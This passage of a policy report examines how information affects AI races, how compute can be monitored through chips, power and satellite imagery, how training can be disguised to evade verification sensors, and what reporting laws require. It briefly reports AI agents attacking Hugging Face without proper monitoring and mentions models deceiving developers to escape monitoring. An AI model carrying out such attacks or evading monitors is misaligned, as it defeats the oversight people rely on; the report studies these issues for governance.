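| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

If the delay is three years, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so both companies will keep an agreement to stop. The agreement fails when the delay is one year, because waiting is then the better choice. But stopping first still isn't worthwhile, because a company's rival probably isn't rational and, even if it is, will take a year to respond. It becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to about seven months.

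Even with a three-month delay, the companies may not stop, because each may hope that the other will stop first. Under the paper's formula, the chance that two rational companies never stop can be as high as 56%.

Faster detection has this harmful effect only over a narrow range of trust. In this example, the chance that the rival is rational must be between about 7% and 12%. Below that range, the companies can't keep an agreement even when detection is slow. Above it, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreement fails. If disasters happened at a rate of 0.6 a year, the range would be about 34% to 42%. Nobody can measure trust between real developers this precisely, so the result is a weak argument against better monitoring. It more strongly supports building trust at the same time and choosing a large improvement in monitoring over a small one.

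A more serious limitation is that *Racing to Ruin* assumes companies can't resume racing once they stop. The pauses of 2026 were all temporary, and a developer that sees its rival pause for two weeks learns little about what the rival will do in the third week. Fudenberg and Koh note that the limit on the race no longer holds if companies can resume. A threat to resume could keep both companies racing past the limit or persuade them to stop before they reach it.

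### When a company's best model is secret

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can pause and resume, and those that advance only as fast as safety research face no danger. In one version, each company keeps its new AI models secret for a fixed time before release, so its rival's information about its progress is always out of date.

This delay makes it more tempting to cheat. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as companies can develop AI, and the delay is a year. A company that secretly develops at full speed will be half a year's work ahead by the time its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't go faster than full speed, so the cheating company keeps its lead until disaster strikes.

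How much delay the companies can tolerate depends on the danger. To illustrate this, suppose that a year of full-speed progress multiplies a company's own profit by 2.7, and that the same progress by its rival divides that profit by 2.6. Most of the gain from progress then comes from being ahead. If companies also discount future profits by 10% a year, and the risk is constant whenever they are ahead of safety research, the paper's formulas give these results:

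| Yearly chance of disaster while ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Pacing can't last |
| 3% | 7 weeks |
| 5% | 7 months |
| 10% | 19 months |
| 40% or more | Any delay |

These inputs are invented, but they show that better information matters most when the danger is neither very low nor very high. When it is very low, companies race even if they can see everything. When it is very high, they can pace themselves even if they see each other's work late, because cheating would be too dangerous for the cheater. In between, a shorter delay can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both companies can also keep developing at full speed, whatever the delay.

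A company can lengthen the delay by holding a model back out of caution. In the example, a four-month delay, about as long as Anthropic held Mythos back, would rule out pacing if the yearly danger were 3%, but not if it were 5%. The company could avoid this by telling others what a model can do before releasing it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could shorten the delay by tracking the company's internal research. But evaluators who have to keep everything confidential won't reassure a rival, so they would need permission to report at least whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace.

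The model probably understates the importance of secret progress because, in it, AI systems earn nothing and pose no danger until companies release them. In practice, companies use unreleased systems to speed up research, so a secret lead can grow. The breach of Hugging Face also shows that an AI system can cause harm before its release.

### What is seen, by whom and how soon

These models seem to disagree about the effect of information because they concern different kinds of it. Armstrong and Emery-Xu study what happens when competitors learn each other's capabilities before making a single choice about safety, while Fudenberg and Koh study competitors who can see and respond to each other's actions.

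| What competitors learn | When it slows the race | When it speeds it up or changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's capability | They are far apart, so cutting corners won't help the one behind | They are close, enmity is high and a small lead is decisive |
| How fast each is developing AI | The danger is moderate and each would respond quickly to cheating | The danger is so low that both prefer to race anyway |
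| Whether a rival has stopped | Each would stop if it saw the other stop | They distrust each other, and detection is fast enough to tempt them to wait but too slow to make stopping first worthwhile |

Information about rivals often reveals both their capability and their pace. Test scores published every few months, for example, show how capable a developer's models are and roughly how fast they are improving. If two developers learned from such scores that they were level, they might cut safety to get ahead. The same scores could also reassure them that neither was rushing. Which effect was stronger would depend on whether they had agreed on a pace and could respond if the other broke the agreement.

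Some measurements are better at showing whether a developer has stopped training while revealing little about who is ahead. A data centre's electricity use, for example, might show that a large training run had stopped without showing how good the resulting model was. This would give a rival the evidence it needed to stop as well.

Information about a rival's progress also differs from the knowledge needed to copy its work. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Inspections could likewise help rivals catch up if inspectors see a company's methods and those methods leak. Inspectors checking only the pace of development should therefore see as few technical details as possible.

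Who has the information also matters. Two companies that learn they are evenly matched may each cut their safety tests to get ahead. If only their government knows, it can require both to finish the tests without telling either how close the other is. It can also confirm to each company that the other is obeying the rule. This works only if officials keep the companies' secrets and have the power to impose a rule.

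A government that is itself in a race might respond to the information as the teams in the Armstrong model do. If American officials learned that China was close behind, they might press their own developers to hurry. Publishing the information would give it to everyone at once, including rivals. It would also let investors, customers and voters object to a developer's conduct, a response that none of these models includes.

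Finally, information has to arrive while competitors can still act on it. A company that learns a year late that a rival has sped up may be too far behind to deter the rival. A government that learns it has exaggerated a threat may already have built a large programme in response.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Fear of a German atomic bomb was one of the main reasons for the Manhattan Project. The race seemed highly decisive, enmity was extreme, and the Allies knew very little about Germany's progress. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some remained worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about Germany's progress was partly why the government put speed first.

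Germany was far from having a bomb. Newsweek reported in 1947 that Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Better information might have weakened support for the project at the start, although Einstein was speaking with hindsight and the decision to build the bomb was not his to make.

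Better information changed much less once the project was under way. Allied investigators in Europe found evidence in late 1944 that the German programme had made little progress, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States still tested its first bomb that July. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the project continued to take unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose. The government had other reasons to finish the bomb, since by then it had spent heavily on it, was at war with Japan, and was beginning to worry about the Soviet Union.

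The missile gap began with a bluff by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In October 1957 he boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. The US Air Force estimated privately that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Americans hurried to build their own missiles instead of giving up.

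By 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the gap did not exist. The United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The American government no longer had to plan for a Soviet force many times larger than the real one, but it continued its build-up and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its true capabilities to the United States. But the United States kept building missiles after 1961, when it knew it was well ahead, which casts some doubt on this. It may have wanted a large lead for its own sake, or found it hard to cancel missiles it had already planned. The case also differs from a race to develop AI, since both countries were making more of a weapon they already knew how to build.

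Timing probably mattered too. The photographs arrived about four years after Khrushchev's boast, when the United States already had factories, budgets and military plans for a large missile force. With the same evidence in 1957, before its first successful test of an intercontinental missile, the government could have planned a smaller force from the start.

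## What chips, data centres and electricity reveal

Many proposals for government visibility into AI start with compute because it is easier to observe than the other inputs to a model. Anyone can email an algorithm or copy a dataset, and researchers carry their best ideas in their heads. American satellites could similarly settle the argument over the missile gap because missiles are large and stay in one place.

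In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue for monitoring compute. A large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power and cooling, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are easy to count, and manufacturers publish their speeds. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, which isn't possible with a published algorithm.

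Very few companies can make the best chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need. (GPUs are the type of chip on which most AI runs.)

The largest sites have also become easier to spot. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that used dozens of megawatts (MW). Epoch AI now tracks 99 sites, and the biggest can draw more than 1,000 MW, enough to power a city the size of San Diego.

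The best time to monitor a model is during training, when its developer uses thousands of chips at once. Someone with a copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run it. Once thieves have stolen a copy or the developer has released the weights, watching data centres won't show who is using the model.

### How long a large training run takes

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and they pass 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) after about three days and 10²⁶ after about 29 days.

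Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips in a standard server use 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.3 kW each. Networking and cooling bring this to roughly 1.5 kW, so 100,000 chips draw about 150 MW. The same arithmetic gives these figures for smaller sites, along with Koopmanschap and Barten's view of how easily outsiders could recognise a site that nobody had tried to hide:

| Chips | Power | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | How visible the site is |
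|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Easy to recognise |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | Mostly recognisable |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | Resembles a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 8 years | 79 years | Fits in a shipping container |

Cooling explains most of the last column. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same rooftop coolers as a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW. But this estimate rests on one study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

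The training times are also rough estimates. Epoch AI thinks most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, and an H100 using them is about twice as fast as the chips in this example. An outsider who doesn't know the number format could therefore misjudge the length of a run by a factor of two.

At the biggest sites, a training run could finish before anyone reacted. Analysts compare sites in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would match a site's computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If all of them were used for one run at the speed in the example, the run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half days.

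### Sales records and cloud customers

Sales records are the best guide to how much compute exists. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

Sales records also show who owns most of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. About 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret project, but a very high one. A million chips like those in the example would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about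 three days, although they would need 1,500 MW and would be very hard to hide in one place.

A sales record shows who bought the chips, but the buyer may pass them on. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reported in November 2026 that President Trump had, for the third time that year, ordered action against companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China.

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them. A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, so it could report large customers to a government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't know how China uses compute without such a "Know Your Customer" scheme. But a customer can rent through a shell company or split its work among several providers. If it rented 20,000 chips from each of five providers, none of them would know it had 100,000.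 A government could add up the orders only if all five reported to it and the customer had used the same name each time.

Even an honest provider may not know what its customers are computing. Sastry and colleagues note that monitoring their workloads would raise privacy concerns and that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

### Permits, electricity and satellite images

American data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and local authorities often publish the application. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers use these documents. The number and size of the generators often indicate the most power a site will need, sometimes before construction has finished. But companies change their plans, and the largest sites increasingly have too little backup to run at full power. Many authorities, especially outside the United States,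 publish no such documents.

Electricity companies could look for data centres among customers with a heavy load that barely changes between day and night. At 10 MW, such a customer could be a data centre, a paper mill, a metal smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Average electricity use also understates an AI data centre's capacity, since these centres typically draw 60–80% of their maximum on average.

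Satellite images help distinguish data centres from other buildings. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then counts and measures the cooling units, estimates how much heat they can remove, and converts this into the power the computers can use. For a Google data centre in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

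Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much an outsider can learn about a site in China. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Coloured smears left by moving fans in satellite images showed that the first building was running by June 2025. In March 2026 a crane still stood over another building, and no water vapour rose from its cooling towers. By May that building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI estimated that by August the site had 170 MW of power for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips.

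The power estimate is more certain than the computing estimate, which also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI believes that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips. An observer who assumed that these were as efficient as Nvidia's would calculate that 170 MW could power about 113,000 H100s, at 1.5 kW each, and would overestimate the site's computing capacity by about 40%.

Epoch AI's cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values when it compared them with other evidence. This range overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the method using the same data. Epoch more cautiously expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 150 MW would then probably have between 107 and 210 MW. In the worked example, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore take between 21 and 41 days instead of 29, even if the observer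 had guessed the chip type correctly.

Some errors have been much larger. Epoch AI's researchers mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so their model at first gave 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI's database is also missing many sites. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 79%. Data centres below 100 MW are harder to find and together could hold many chips. A government could fill some gaps with better satellites and confidential records, at least on its own territory.

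### Developers' reports and records kept by chips

Only the developer can easily explain what a training run was for, how the model performed in tests and which safeguards it has. The developer's report, whether mandatory or voluntary, can therefore contain almost everything a government wants to know. But the developer can leave things out, make mistakes or lie.

Physical evidence can expose some false reports. If a company claimed to have used a 150 MW site only for light testing in March, but the site ran at full power all month, the company would have to explain the discrepancy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter check. Inspectors would rerun small samples of the declared work on computers they trust, to see whether they got the reported results. They would then check that all the declared work added up to the amount of computing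 the site had done.

Chips could also record their own activity. Some already have security features that check their software when they start up or protect data while they process it. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most precise evidence of any method. But inspectors would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and existing chips that weren't secure enough might have to be replaced. Chinese and American inspectors would have little reason to trust records kept by each other's chips.

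*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that tools such as built-in meters and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules "do not yet exist at governance grade". Today's chips report their power use and temperature through software that the operator controls, so an operator could record these readings during permitted work and replay them while doing something else.

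### What a FLOP count leaves out

A data centre that draws 150 MW for a month could be used to train a new model or to run an old one for millions of customers. Epoch AI warns that a data centre can run many jobs at once and divide its chips among several users, and contracts between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret.

The size of a training run is also an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Larger runs generally produce more capable models, but a small model that specialises in biology could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

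FLOP counts don't show what safeguards a model has. For example, the same training run produced both Claude Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. Power readings from OpenAI's data centres in July 2026 would not have shown that its agents were attacking Hugging Face or that nobody was monitoring them properly.

A compute threshold is therefore most useful for deciding which developers to examine more closely. It is less suitable for separating safe models from dangerous ones, and people disagree widely about where to set such a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties that would ban training runs above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the example would reach the lowest limit in seven hours and the highest in nine and a half months.

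Any fixed compute limit will also produce odd results for models close to it. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is 3% below a limit of 10²⁵, and that gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

### Why the signal is getting weaker

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). At the central rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ about 27 months later. The same drop would take 17 months at the fast end of the interval and almost four years at the slow end. A government that wanted its compute threshold to keep covering the same abilities would have to keep lowering it, at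 a rate it could only estimate roughly.

The average may also not apply equally to large and small projects. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain came from methods that help most at large scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower than people thought. If so, a hidden site with 1,000 chips has benefited less from better algorithms than the eight-month figure suggests. Both studies mainly concern pretraining, and neither can show how much developers have gained from newer ways of using compute.

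Developers can improve a model after pretraining through reinforcement learning. Much of the compute for this goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks like ordinary use by customers. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer, or by running many copies and choosing the best result. A count that stops at the end of pretraining leaves out the compute used for all of this.

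A developer can also split a training run between sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each would together have as many chips as the 150 MW site, but each would draw only 7.5 MW, below the level at which satellites reliably find them. Splitting a run is inefficient at present because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data over slow long-distance connections, but researchers are developing methods that need less communication.

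Developers also save compute when they use distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a more capable one. The new model's FLOP count then understates its abilities, because much of the work went into the more capable model.

Finally, a company can move chips between customers and research without any visible change. Suppose it has a million chips, all normally used to serve customers. If it switched a tenth of them to training, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days. Its buildings would look the same and its electricity bill might hardly change. Customers might notice slower service, but they wouldn't know why. This is a particular problem for any agreement to slow research, because Gan's racing companies differ from his careful ones mainly in how they divide their chips.

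The largest projects remain visible despite these changes. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the biggest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the leading developers are becoming easier to watch. Developers behind them are harder to watch because they can reach last year's abilities with less compute than the leaders needed.

### Verifying an international agreement

No agreement between the United States and China limits AI development, so nobody has yet had to verify one. Even a simpler arrangement, the two countries' emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, was not yet working when VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported on it in mid-November.

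Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing is what its owner claims, and checking for undeclared computing at known or secret sites. They describe six types of evidence that could help: security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power or other physical signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

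Researchers have made the most experimental progress with sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 AI models and did 25 other kinds of work. A program that learned from these recordings told training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including for models that weren't in the data it learned from. Training stands out because the chip regularly pauses its main calculations to update the model's parameters, which causes a brief dip in power use.

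Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training in four ways. For three of them, the program caught at least 99% of the attempts, even when it had never seen that method. The fourth mixed small updates to the model with long stretches of ordinary use, and the program caught it only 48–88% of the time. An extra test for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

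A verifier can't anticipate every way to disguise a workload. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore used recordings of permitted work alone as a reference and had a program flag anything that looked different. On one H200 GPU, the program detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

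At that false alarm rate, 100,000 chips with one monitor each would send inspectors about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could look for that pattern and ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has tested this on a real cluster. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

The method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson set his threshold using about 28 minutes of recordings. When he added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to be sure what the chips were doing during the recording, which is the problem they were trying to solve.

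Measuring a whole building would need far fewer sensors. Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm in readings from a single meter. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise in the paper, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training with the disguise took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result.

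These results come entirely from simulated data centres. In the simulation, one job uses 90% of the power available for AI, so the rhythm would be fainter at a site that trained a model on a tenth of its chips and served customers with the rest. Other machines with a similar cycle can cause false alarms. Data centres may also have an innocent reason to smooth out the rhythm, because large power swings are a problem for the electricity grid.

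Sensors can reveal too much as well as too little. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals like the ones these sensors measure to recover the structure and parameters of AI models. A meter that samples slowly at the edge of a site should reveal much less than a fast-sampling probe on every chip, so states that fear espionage may accept it more readily.

Devices that record traffic between chips are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design that two rival states could both trust. The device would provide raw evidence of what a known cluster had done, but could not help find an unknown one.

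Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and states could set them up fairly quickly. Inspections have worked between rivals before. The START I nuclear weapons treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. But a country that kept its secret project small and chose loyal staff might escape all these methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models need less compute, the search for hidden sites will fail first. Tracking each new chip from the factory would help, because inspectors would then only have to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. Even so, a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. In the worked example, a site with 100,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month.

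An agreement that covered smaller clusters would depend more on tracking chips and on informants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would monitor anyone with more than about 16 H100s. That many chips would draw about 24 kW, far too little for any satellite to detect. The draft cites an estimate that ideal verification tools would take two to five years to develop, while less secure ones could be ready within months.

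## What governments can see today

Governments have to rely on developers for much of what they need to know about AI models. As of December 2026, California and the European Union require developers to report some of this information, and New York will from January 2027. The US federal government and the United Kingdom rely on what companies volunteer. China requires companies to file details of services they offer to the public.

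| Who receives reports | Who is covered | Training under way | Internal use | Incidents | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Volunteers only | Nothing required | Nothing required | Nothing required | Voluntary access for up to 30 days beforehand |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Nothing required | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Public report by the day of release |
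| New York's Department of Financial Services, from 1 January 2027 | Largely as in California | Nothing required | Largely as in California | Within 72 hours | Largely as in California |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP for the European market | Notice within two weeks of knowing a model will pass the threshold | Little, unless the model is also for sale | "Without undue delay" | Technical documents and risk assessments |
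| The UK's AI Security Institute | Volunteers only | Nothing required | Nothing required | Nothing required | Voluntary testing |
| The Cyberspace Administration of China | Public services that could influence opinion | Nothing required | Exempt | No separate duty for frontier models | Security assessment and filing |

### The federal duty that disappeared

The United States briefly had an unusually broad reporting duty. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data). They also had to report their safety test results and how they protected the model from theft.

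The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and computing power. That capacity equals 100,000 of the example chips from the discussion of data centres.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter. Companies would have declared any training run or cluster they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds, then had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Advance notice would have given officials a chance to ask about a run before it began. Reports on past work would often have arrived too late, since a cluster above the threshold can finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a month.

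The department never completed the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and no federal requirement has replaced it.

### Testing by invitation

The federal government still tests AI models, but only under voluntary agreements between developers and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute. They agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

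On 2 June 2026 Trump added a separate programme for models with advanced hacking abilities by executive order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

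Officials could see a model fairly early through this programme, because a developer may share it with trusted partners long before the public can use it. But the NSA's threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days also come just before a release, by which time the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months.

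The Trump administration completed the details of its framework for testing AI models in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It has kept them confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the test results or say who took part. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra for testing.

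It makes sense to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. But secrecy about who took part is a problem when companies are racing. If Anthropic doesn't know whether Google has submitted its latest model, the programme gives Anthropic no assurance that a month of testing won't put the company behind.

### The White House Accord

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

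- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees repairs.

These controls apply "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord therefore covers training, which most reporting laws don't. But the auditors report to the company's board, which isn't required to share their findings with a government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies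 could both pass their audits after very different checks.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would face no fine, but it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's anger.

At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors may start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. An experienced auditor could use that month to help write better standards, but the earliest audits will probably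 be of little use for comparing the companies.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The most developed bill on reporting is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of changes that would let stricter state laws remain in force.

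Trahan's new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would go beyond reporting and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

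The Democrats won both houses in November and seem keen to legislate, but Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the main American law on frontier AI. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose.

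All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a test, though not one designed to provoke deception, so it is doubtful whether OpenAI would have had to report it under this law.

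The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company might still comply to protect its reputation, but the fine itself would hardly affect a decision about a major launch.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments in 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Its auditors would have statutory backing, which auditors under the White House Accord lack.

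Other states have had more trouble requiring incident reports. Utah's HB 286 would have required them within 15 days, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the senate majority leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

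A company that wants to sell in California has to follow California's rules, wherever it is based. But the reports go to the state government, and the law doesn't give the US federal government or any foreign government an automatic right to see them.

### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the two-week period can start before training does. Among the rules in force compared here, the EU's is therefore the only one under which a government can learn about a frontier model while it is still in training.

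Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the European threshold but below the higher one set by American states. If the estimate is right, training GPT-5 would not by itself have brought OpenAI under California's law.

After notifying the Commission, developers must assess and reduce the model's risks, keep technical documents, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

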